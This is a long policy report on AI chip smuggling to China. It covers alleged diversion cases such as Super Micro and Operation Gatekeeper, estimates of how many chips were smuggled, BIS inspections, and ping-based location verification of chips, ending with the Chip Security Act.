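Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. TSMC had presumably counted and billed for every chip, but it was wrong about who the customer was. An auditor who compared the foundry's output with its invoices would have found no discrepancy.

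BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule for foundries. As issued, it requires them to presume that any chip made with a 16-nanometre process or better is a controlled AI chip. A foundry can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion). Foundries must also report to BIS on sales to newer customers, whom it considers more likely to divert chips.

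The transistor limit is a sensible test because the packaging company handles the finished product and does not have to rely on the designer's description. A front company can lie more easily about who will use a chip than about its size. But the reports still come from foundries, which want the orders, and BIS has to notice when a report is wrong. Someone outside that system exposed the Huawei dies by obtaining a processor, opening it and finding a die as distinctive as CFC-11 is in the air.

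### China's own production

Chinese factories fall outside the American reporting system, and outsiders have had very mixed success counting their output. Cambricon, a chip designer listed in Shanghai, reported making 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and selling 117,436. Epoch subtracts about 7,000 small chips for other devices from the number sold, which leaves roughly 110,000 AI chips, each with about a quarter of the computing power of an H100.

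Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange and publishes no such figure. Epoch collected estimates of its 2025 output of Ascend processors from the research firms SemiAnalysis and Bernstein and from the US Commerce Department:

| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 |
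| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

The highest estimate is four times the lowest. Epoch suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely in China, and the TSMC case supports this. Each 910B uses one processor die and each 910C uses two, so Epoch's figures for 2024 and 2025 imply about 1.9 million dies in total. Nearly all of them could have come from the 2 million that Huawei allegedly got from TSMC. Huawei also relied on imported HBM until the United States tightened its controls.

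Epoch converts its 2025 figure into 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range looks too narrow, since the Commerce Department's number converts to about 155,000 H100-equivalents even if every chip were the stronger 910C.

Epoch estimates that Huawei made about 5 per cent of the AI computing power sold worldwide in 2025. An error as large as Huawei's entire output would barely change the world total, but it would matter a great deal in an agreement that limited China's production. Federal Reserve staff (2026) already treat the available data on Chinese AI data centres as lower bounds because so little about them is public.

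## Smuggled servers and the limits of inspection

A factory count shows how many chips exist, but someone has to visit a buyer to see whether it still has the ones it bought. Exporters and BIS both make such visits. American prosecutors say that in 2025 a smuggling ring tried to deceive both about servers built by Super Micro.

### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian company that builds AI servers. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Super Micro is not a defendant. It has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor, and its chief executive says they deceived the company too.

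The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers whose customers were in China. They allegedly had executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use, with false documents naming it as the end user. Prosecutors say that Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and that a logistics firm then sent them on to China, although nobody had a licence.

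Prosecutors say that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The $2.5 billion is the total that Company-1 bought, although it is usually quoted as the size of the scheme. The Justice Department gives a figure for the diverted servers only for those few weeks in 2025. At $35,000 to $49,000 per chip, the price range that Juniewicz used for chips in complete servers, $510 million would buy 10,000 to 15,000 chips, and $2.5 billion would buy 51,000 to 71,000.

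According to the indictment, as recounted in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Super Micro's own compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Prosecutors also allege that the conspirators presented substitutes for servers that had already gone to China, first when the company's auditors came in August 2025 and again when the Commerce Department inspected that December.

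When it announced the charges, the Justice Department did not say what first led investigators to the scheme. The Commerce Department was already checking Company-1's purchases by December 2025, and surveillance cameras recorded the preparations for its inspection. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, about two years before that inspection.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that his plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang is still at large in Taiwan, and the allegations against both remain unproven.

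A grand jury subpoenaed Super Micro, and Liaw's lawyer argued that the company's answers might help the defence. The court then postponed his trial to March 2027, Rubenfeld (2026) reported in June in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. By December, EconoTimes was giving his next court date as 3 May 2027. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has also subpoenaed the company, according to Fortune (2026), and in August Super Micro said it had dismissed some employees for breaking company rules.

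The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, drew a lesson about company compliance in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). If the indictment is right, Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the suspicious orders and acted on them, but a board member and a general manager were working against the staff. In that case, a better checklist would not have helped much, though an auditor who did not answer to the company might have.

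### Cases that began with a tip

More is public about how a Texas investigation that officials call Operation Gatekeeper began. BIS special agent Tyler Fox described it in an affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025). Around 10 May 2025, agents received information that pallets of Nvidia chips bound for China were in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later they went there, one of them undercover, and found people relabelling the chips. BIS detained the goods. The intended recipient thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and one of the alleged conspirators offered $1 million to get them back.

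Fox does not say who supplied the information. Official records would have been a poor substitute, because the network's export filings described the chips as other goods. Even the logistics company that ran the warehouse typically received orders that listed only the number, weight and size of the pallets.

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department says that he and others exported or tried to export H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million between October 2024 and May 2025. At $25,000 to $32,000 each, that is 5,000 to 6,400 chips. Fox accuses Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company, of helping to get the detained chips back, but the charges against Yuan were still allegations when Fox signed the affidavit.

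Singapore's case also began with a tip. Home affairs minister K. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that police began investigating a set of server sales after an anonymous report. Prosecutors have since added fraud and money laundering charges against four people and charged four companies (Hsiao, 2026, *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*). Officials have said only that the servers "may have contained" Nvidia chips under American controls.

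Other American cases involve smaller buyers. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people in Florida. Prosecutors say the declared buyer, Janford Realtor, had never completed a property deal, so a routine check of company records might have raised questions. In March 2026 the department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* announced charges against three people accused of trying to buy chips from a Californian hardware firm and send them to China through Thailand.

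EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions. Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China.

These cases depended heavily on tips. So did the discovery of the foam makers using CFC-11, but air measurements had already shown that someone was cheating and roughly how much. Investigators of chip smuggling have no comparable measurement for estimating how many cases they are missing. Some members of Congress want to encourage more tips by offering rewards.

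### How many chips have reached China

The best-known estimate is from June 2025, when Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Nobody had a count, so they worked from press reports and other public evidence of smuggling.

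| Estimate | What it covers | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | All smuggling to China, 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Public evidence of smuggling |
| Epoch AI | All smuggling to China up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (median) | Public evidence of smuggling |
| Juniewicz | Malaysia to China, 2024–2025 | 65,000–91,000 chips | Gap between two countries' customs records |
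| Super Micro indictment | Company-1's purchases, 2024–2025 | 51,000–71,000 chips | Alleged sales of $2.5 billion, at Juniewicz's prices |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some chips twice. They also use different units. A B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, does about two and a half times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so Epoch's 660,000 H100-equivalents could be 660,000 H100s or about 260,000 B200s. Epoch's figure also covers several years, so it is closer to the CNAS figure than it looks.

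The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has come to light. Suppose the known cases add up to 60,000 chips. The total is 120,000 if they are half of all smuggling and 600,000 if they are a tenth. Estimators have to pick a share with very little evidence. The known cases are also hard to count, because two newspapers may report the same shipment and a reported price may be for a chip, a board of eight chips or a whole server.

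The indictment makes the bottom of the CNAS range harder to believe. If prosecutors are right, one buyer sent 10,000 to 15,000 chips to China in a few weeks of 2025, at least as many as the low estimate for all smuggling to China in 2024. Smuggling may have grown between the two periods, but a total of 10,000 a year would mean that investigators happened to find nearly all of it. The case is little help in judging the top of the range, because it doesn't show how many other firms like Company-1 there are.

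At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang acknowledged for the first time that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee's chairman (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Three days earlier, the company had announced a new compliance post reporting to him and the board.

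Huang's two statements are compatible, because Nvidia is responsible for what its resellers do only if it knew or deliberately ignored the signs. Senators therefore asked what Nvidia knew, particularly about its sales to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose chips it could not fully account for (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). They also pressed him on how many chips had been diverted. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire 2026) examines the questions that the hearing left open.

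### What BIS does after export

Once goods have been exported, BIS's main tool is the end-use check, a visit to confirm that they reached the declared user and are still there. BIS counted about 1,500 checks in fiscal year 2023, covering all controlled products, not just chips. It had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad at the time, and CNAS researchers found that year that a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. American officials have no right to enter a building in another country, so they need the owner's consent and often the host government's.

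The staffing helps explain why Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit private auditors to do much of the work. No accreditation system exists yet. The requested $450 million would also have to cover BIS's enforcement of its other export controls.

Between visits, BIS depends on paperwork. Its record-keeping rules do not require an ordinary buyer to keep an inventory log of its chips. Data centres that BIS has approved in advance (Data Center Validated End Users) must keep such logs and report twice a year. These reports are the chip rules' closest equivalent to an Article 7 return, and they have the same weakness, since the data centre supplies the figures itself. They are also infrequent compared with how quickly chips can be diverted. The alleged diversion of $510 million worth of servers could have taken place entirely between two reports, with months to spare.

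Until recently BIS had even less information about many sales. In one Los Angeles case, EconoTimes reports, the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, where exports then needed no licence, and the paperwork looked valid when they left. Since the November 2026 rule, exporters generally need a licence for both countries. Inspectors can later check the details in an honest application, and a false statement on file can help prosecutors.

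Reuters reported in August 2025 that American investigators had also hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, including Dell and Super Micro machines, that they thought likely to be diverted. Such trackers, long used in export enforcement, work while the servers are in transit, when the chips are switched off and cannot answer a signal. But investigators have to suspect a shipment before they put a tracker in it, so trackers are good for proving where one consignment went but poor for estimating how many others were diverted.

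### An on-site inspection, step by step

Avellar and Grunewald describe how a data centre inspection should run. Before the visit, the company sends in its export licence, its statement of how it will use the chips, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, and shipping records showing what arrived. It also names the people who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors use this information to work out what they should find.

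On arrival, inspectors check that the people who meet them are the people on the list. Prosecutors allege that in the December 2025 inspection Sun posed as an assistant from a law firm representing the buyer. The inspectors then count the machines and compare the total with the company's list and BIS's own records. They read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, look at the data centre's equipment database, and confirm that the hardware works. Attestation, in which a running chip proves its identity with a secret key built into it, is the most reliable check but takes more time.

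The inspectors photograph what they check, with the time and location recorded in each image, and save copies of the matching inventory records. Their report lists the serial numbers, any discrepancies and the company's explanations. BIS can use the report to decide whether to inspect again and whether to renew a licence.

A discrepancy can have causes other than smuggling. Suppose an operator has a licence for 500 servers and inspectors find 440 running. The operator says 40 are in a storeroom and 20 have gone back to the maker for repair. The inspectors can open the storeroom and ask the maker about the other 20. The maker's answer is more valuable because it does not come from the operator.

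Inspection depends on knowing which chips should be in the building. BIS's records of past shipments leave out later resales, repairs and moves to another site. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector who knows only the total number of chips can still learn something, because some buildings plainly cannot hold as many as the buyer bought.

Super Micro's auditors recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes. At eight chips each, that would be about 17,000 chips, worth $590 million to $830 million at the prices above. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in two years, so even a genuine count would have covered only a quarter to a third of its purchases, unless it had other sites or placed many of its orders later. An auditor with both numbers would have had reason to ask where the rest were.

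Electricity supply is a second test. At up to 10 kilowatts each, 2,107 servers would need up to about 21 megawatts, and an inspector could ask the power company whether the site has such a supply. The inspector should ask the utility rather than the tenant because prosecutors allege that false leases exaggerated Company-1's data centre space. But servers in boxes use no electricity, and a buyer can plausibly say it is waiting for its data centre to be finished, since such delays are common. Stored servers are therefore the hardest case for an inspector, who can neither measure their power use nor easily query them for identification.

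### Inspecting by video

Video monitoring costs less than on-site inspection. In one version, fixed cameras film the racks and stream the video to an auditor. Each camera has a digital certificate that identifies it to the auditor, and is in view of another camera so that any tampering is filmed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating housings. In the 1990s, UN inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq.

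In another version, an employee walks through the building with a camera while the auditor gives directions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. This suits buildings where nobody can install permanent cameras. The instructions have to be unpredictable because AI can now generate convincing video in real time, and a company could show the auditor a data centre that does not exist.

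Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of on-site inspections as high and that of both kinds of video inspection as medium. CSET, which judged the options on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, also ranks physical inspections above video. That seems right, since an inspector in the room can touch the equipment. The advantage is smaller when the inspector has an incomplete list or is not independent of the seller. In the Super Micro case, the alleged deception targeted people who were in the warehouse.

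Iraq also shows the risk of inspecting only what a party declares. The IAEA at first concentrated on checking declared facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began to base its inspections on an assessment of everything it knew about a country. Chip inspectors have the same problem, because a buyer who has diverted chips will not list the building in Shenzhen where they are running. Inspectors can discover that the chips are missing from their declared address, but only if they choose that address from all those declared.

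CSET recommends using physical inspections to follow up leads from a system in which chips respond to a timed signal.

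## Locating a chip by signal delay

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to reply to a message limits how far away it can be. A server at a known location sends the message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within a few thousandths of a second, the chip cannot be on another continent.

Computer scientists first developed location by signal delay for other uses, such as cloud storage. Brass and Aarne applied it to smuggled chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Researchers now call the method ping-based or delay-based location verification.

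### Why satellite positioning does not serve

A GPS receiver can find its position to within 3 to 100 metres. Timing methods are accurate only to within 10 to 1,000 km, but IAPS preferred them because GPS is easy to fool. Equipment costing about $200 can transmit false satellite signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. Genuine signals are faint and often do not reach inside a data centre, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also notes.

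Even with a perfect satellite signal, the chip would have to work out its own position and report it, so the regulator would rely on equipment in the owner's possession. Europe's Galileo satellites now offer signed signals that are much harder to fake, and a data centre near a border could install an antenna as a second check. But a genuine signal only shows where the antenna is, and a long cable could connect the antenna to a chip elsewhere.

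IAPS also considered having chips report the phone masts, wifi routers or internet addresses around them. These methods can be accurate to within 50 to 500 metres in a city, but they depend on insecure public systems, and most would need an antenna on the chip.

### What the server and the chip do

The method relies on attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret number, called a private key, into each chip and issues a certificate with a matching public key. The chip uses the private key to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but nobody can produce one without the private key. The exchange then goes like this:

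1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, picks a long random number (the challenge), sends it to the chip and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the number and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The challenge has to be random because otherwise a computer near the landmark server could send back an old reply. The signature shows that the reply came from this chip. The server times the reply, so altering the chip's clock does not help the owner.

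Most AI chips can't run the whole protocol by themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same machine relays the messages. A later engineering plan with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, says that this processor must only relay the signed replies. If it held a copy of the chip's key, it could sign replies without the chip.

The distance calculation is short:

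Greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels out and back. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of up to 100 km. In a vacuum, light covers 300 km per millisecond, which raises that limit to 150 km. The fibre figure suits nearly all internet traffic, but radio and satellite links carry signals at close to the vacuum speed, so a cautious regulator would use 150 km.

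A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server but can't make the signal travel faster than light. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore treats a fast reply as proof that the chip is near the server, but a slow reply as only weak evidence that it is far away, since a congested line can also delay the reply of a nearby chip.

### Singapore and Hanoi

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore receives a signed reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip is at most 1,000 km away through fibre, or 1,500 km at the vacuum speed. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not there or on the Chinese mainland. (China also has outposts on reefs in the South China Sea, the closest about 1,300 km from Singapore, but nobody is likely to build a large data centre on one.)

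If a server in Hanoi receives the same reply, the delay does not show whether the chip is in China, because the border is only about 140 km away. A circle of 1,000 km around Hanoi includes Nanning and Shenzhen.

| | Server in Singapore | Server in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest large Chinese territory | Hainan, about 1,970 km | Land border, about 140 km |
| Fastest possible reply from there through fibre | 19.7 ms | 1.4 ms |
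| Fastest possible reply from there at the vacuum speed | 13.1 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Does a 10 ms reply rule out China? | Yes | No |

To show that a chip is on the Vietnamese side, the Hanoi server would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, or 0.9 to allow for the fastest links. A chip elsewhere in Hanoi could in principle reply that quickly, but producing the signature takes time and every router on the way adds a little more. One extra millisecond would use up most of the margin.

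Moving the server does not widen the margin, which depends on how far the chip is from the border. A server 100 km south of Hanoi is 240 km from the border, so it could accept a reply of up to 2.4 milliseconds. But a signal to Hanoi and back takes at least 1 millisecond, which leaves the same margin of 1.4 milliseconds. The engineering plan calls for extra servers in such places, naming Taiwan and South Korea. These do help, because signals to a nearby server take a more direct route and lose less time on detours.

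The Singapore reply also doesn't rule out that the chip has left the building named in its licence, or even the country, because Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are both within 1,000 km of the server.

### Narrowing the circle

The speed of light gives a reliable upper limit on a chip's distance, but it overstates that distance because cables bend and routers delay signals. To get a tighter estimate, the landmark servers first measure the signal delays between one another. Since the distances between the servers are known, these measurements show how far a signal usually travels in a given time. The engineering plan uses a method that Sheng and colleagues published in 2024, which fits a curve of distance against delay so that about 95 per cent of the measurements fall below it.

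When a chip connects, the first server passes the chip's network address to other servers near its expected location. Each sends the chip about 20 pings and keeps only the fastest reply, because congestion can only add delay. That reply time sets the chip's maximum distance from the server, which is the radius of a circle around the server. The chip should be where the circles overlap. The calculation still works if an attacker controls some of the servers.

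The tighter estimate is less secure than the speed-of-light limit. About one measurement in twenty falls outside the curve even when everyone is honest, and a smuggler with an unusually direct private line could make a chip appear closer than it is. According to IAPS, one way to do this is with dark fibre, unused cable that avoids the ordinary internet's queues and detours, but doing it for many chips at once would take money and expertise.

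Ordinary network routing causes errors too. In some countries, internet companies send domestic traffic abroad and back, which makes a local chip look distant. The plan would therefore repeat the measurements over hours or days and flag a chip only if the readings were consistently wrong.

### Tests so far

The most commonly cited accuracy figures come from computers on the ordinary internet. According to the engineering plan, Kohls and colleagues located machines in Europe to within 100 km in 2022, using 80 landmarks chosen from a network of 3,500 computers. Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy, and that a firmware update could add the feature to chips.

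CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light travels that distance and back through fibre in a third of a millisecond. That accuracy is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not two data centres in the same city.

Developers have also demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, as Transformer reported. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign page supporting the bill, also cites H100 prototypes. This matters because millions of H100s, an older design, are already in use. But the demonstrations test only whether the chip can take part in the exchange. Accuracy depends mainly on the landmark servers and the networks between them. Nobody has yet run such a system across a large fleet of chips with many owners, some of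 whom would want it to fail.

Alphabet may have the closest thing to a working system. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report in which two sources said the company uses something similar to track its own Tensor chips across its data centres, to protect against theft. Alphabet's task is easier than a regulator's would be because it controls the chips, the buildings and the network.

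*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a June 2026 experiment that tried the method on rented chips. The test recognised each chip by its physical characteristics, without needing the manufacturer's keys. It located a B200 to within 79 km in a region with many landmarks, but it located a V100, a much older chip, only to within 298 km because the nearest usable landmark was farther away. The test needs a cooperative host, because an uncooperative one can slow its replies or stop answering.

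Physical fingerprints could also make up for a weakness in attestation. Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key and have another computer answer in its place. Tee and Happel propose identifying the hardware itself in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, and their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100 per cent accuracy. The tests were small, however, and a regulator would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

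### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Customers could use it to monitor their chips across several data centres. It is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), and until recently it was also optional.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" companies (newer firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Nvidia said the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from server data and communication delays.

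Nvidia has not given a date for the new rule, said which chips it covers, or explained what happens to a company that refuses. The software covers just over 100,000 data centre chips, about 1.4 per cent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips shipped outside China by October 2025 and a smaller share of the total today.

Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Nvidia supports the attestation behind the tool only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips. That would exclude the 4 million Hopper chips, including the H100s and H200s in many of the smuggling cases. The H100 prototypes suggest that this gap is due more to Nvidia's software than to the hardware.

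The tool is also a poor independent check, because BIS would get its evidence from the customer, through software written by the seller. Because of this conflict of interest, CSET wants an outside party to run any such system.

### CSET's assessment

CSET's September 2026 report is the fullest assessment of the options. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's interview with the report's co-author Jacob Feldgoise, gives the results for five groups of methods. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four of CSET's standards (verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability).

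Avellar and Grunewald rated several of the same methods that summer:

| Method | CSET | Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Ping-based verification | Meets all four standards | High effectiveness |
| Physical inspection | Meets all four standards | High effectiveness |
| Video inspection | Not secure enough | Medium effectiveness |
| Returning chips for inspection | Not secure enough | High effectiveness |
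| Inventory software | Not secure enough | Not rated |
| Satellite or network-based location | Not secure enough | Not rated |

The two teams disagree most about returning chips. Avellar and Grunewald would ask users at random, and at short notice, to send back a particular chip. This may work well against a buyer whose chips are hard to recover, but a smuggler with a few days' warning could have one flown back from Shenzhen, so the deadline matters a lot.

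Brass and Aarne estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, the price of 30 to 40 H100s. CSET more recently described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". Even at a hundred times the 2024 estimate, the system would cost about 0.1 per cent of Nvidia's computing revenue for fiscal year 2025, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

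CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare ping-based verification with physical inspection. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. This result depends on assumptions about how often honest chips fail to answer and how often smugglers get away with false replies. The advantage of ping-based verification grows with the number of chips, since a server can query another thousand chips for almost nothing, while an inspector has to travel to them.

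CSET still gives the method only qualified support. It expects the method to give BIS leads by flagging chips that are out of place, and to raise smugglers' costs by forcing them to work around it. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling those costs would deter. The report also describes "significant shortcomings" that its researchers think have had too little attention. They would first let companies choose any method that meets the four standards, then have BIS decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one.

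Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly as on-site inspection and call it non-invasive. They are more positive partly because they want a first line of detection that shows inspectors where to go. The method can miss many chips and still be useful for that purpose, but it would be weak evidence that a country has no smuggled chips.

### When chips do not answer

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip that is switched off cannot respond. A running chip may also fail to respond, because its owner has to let the landmark servers' messages through the firewall, which a smuggler in Shenzhen has no reason to do. The sign of a smuggled chip will therefore usually be that it stops responding, and rarely a delay measurement that places it in China.

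Scientists could measure CFC-11 without the foam makers' consent, but a regulator can check a chip's location only while its owner cooperates. The regulator must therefore require chips to respond to these checks and treat a missing response as suspicious.

Some chips with honest owners will also fail to respond. Suppose a million chips must respond once a week, and 1 per cent of the honestly owned ones miss the check because of repairs, power cuts, a move or a badly configured firewall. That is about 10,000 chips. If smugglers have another 2,000 and none of those respond, investigators have a list of 12,000 chips, five-sixths of which belong to honest owners. Even at eight chips to a server, the list covers 1,500 servers, about as many as all the end-use checks BIS made in fiscal year 2023.

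Investigators could shorten the list by looking for clusters. If all 2,000 smuggled chips came from one buyer, that buyer would have 2,000 silent chips where 20 would be normal. If smugglers took 20 chips from each of a hundred buyers with 2,000 apiece, each buyer would have about 40 silent chips, twice the usual number, but a few failed power supplies could have the same effect. The method is therefore much better at exposing smuggling concentrated in one buyer than smuggling spread across many.

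A large buyer can still say that servers that don't respond are in storage, an excuse that also makes inspections harder. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are right, many of the diverted servers may never have been switched on at the declared site, and a landmark server would have recorded nothing. If the licence had required each chip to respond within, for example, 60 days of delivery, the missing responses would have given BIS a reason to visit months before the inspection of December 2025.

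The engineering plan would also have owners report when they resell a chip, retire it or take it offline. These reports would take many legitimate chips off the list, but they are only the owners' own declarations, and a smuggler can file a false one.

Older chips are another gap. Owners have to install any new firmware, and the people holding chips already in China will not. Those chips would also fail to respond, but BIS would learn nothing from that because they had never responded.

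### The right place and the wrong user

A chip can be at its licensed location while a forbidden customer uses it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raised this objection in May 2025, shortly after senators proposed a tracking law.

The article also argued that nobody could track chips in real time on a large scale. That objection looks weaker now, since occasional checks would be enough to show that a chip is still in the right country.

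Signal delays can't show who is using a chip. McGuire writes that Megaspeed secured a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba to be its main customer and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because Megaspeed was a Singaporean company on paper. Any of those chips that stayed in South-East Asia would have passed every location check. Identifying such customers would require the operator's records.

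### The backdoor dispute

At the end of July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report of the regulator's statement, which said American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's chips. The regulator published no technical evidence. A few days later a senior American official said Washington was discussing software or physical changes to chips to improve location tracking, according to *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2025).

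Nvidia made a similar argument against a legal requirement, summing up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The security worry is reasonable because verification adds code to a chip and a path through the owner's firewall. An attacker might exploit a mistake in either one, and every chip of the same model would share that mistake.

Supporters answer that the exchange is very limited. The chip signs a random number, and the server identifies the chip and estimates roughly how far away it is. The server receives none of the customer's data and cannot switch the chip off. IAPS adds that the method would let owners prove a claim about where their chips are, but would not allow anyone to monitor chips against their owners' will.

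The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also argues that the proposed Chip Security Act forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring one. A chipmaker could still choose to add a shutdown function.

The fear of remote shutdown has some basis, because some advocates of location checks have proposed it. IAPS discussed chips that would stop working, or lose some performance, if nobody could confirm their location, and compared this to printer cartridges that work only in one region. The engineering plan also favours throttling chips that fail verification, but only after thorough tests of the system. Shutdown or throttling would give owners a strong reason to keep their chips responding to location checks, but any false reading could cause an outage at an innocent company.

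Nvidia weakened its objection when it decided to require Fleet Intelligence abroad, since it evidently thinks software can report a chip's location without creating an unacceptable vulnerability. Foreign buyers may still distrust a system answerable to the US government, and CSIS asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. For now, buyers have few alternatives because Huawei's output is still small.

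## The Chip Security Act and other US bills

Timing a chip's replies can verify its location only if the owner has to let the chip reply, and no US law yet requires that. Members of Congress have been trying to pass such a law, the Chip Security Act, since May 2025. The first version would have given exporters six months to start fitting every advanced chip with a way to verify its location. After a year of redrafting, the bill would instead have the Commerce Department choose a method of detecting smuggled chips, which could be audits of customers' buildings.

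### Location checks within 180 days

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), S. 1705, on 8 May 2025. A week later Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R. 3447, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy affiliate of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, lists six other original cosponsors, three from each party.

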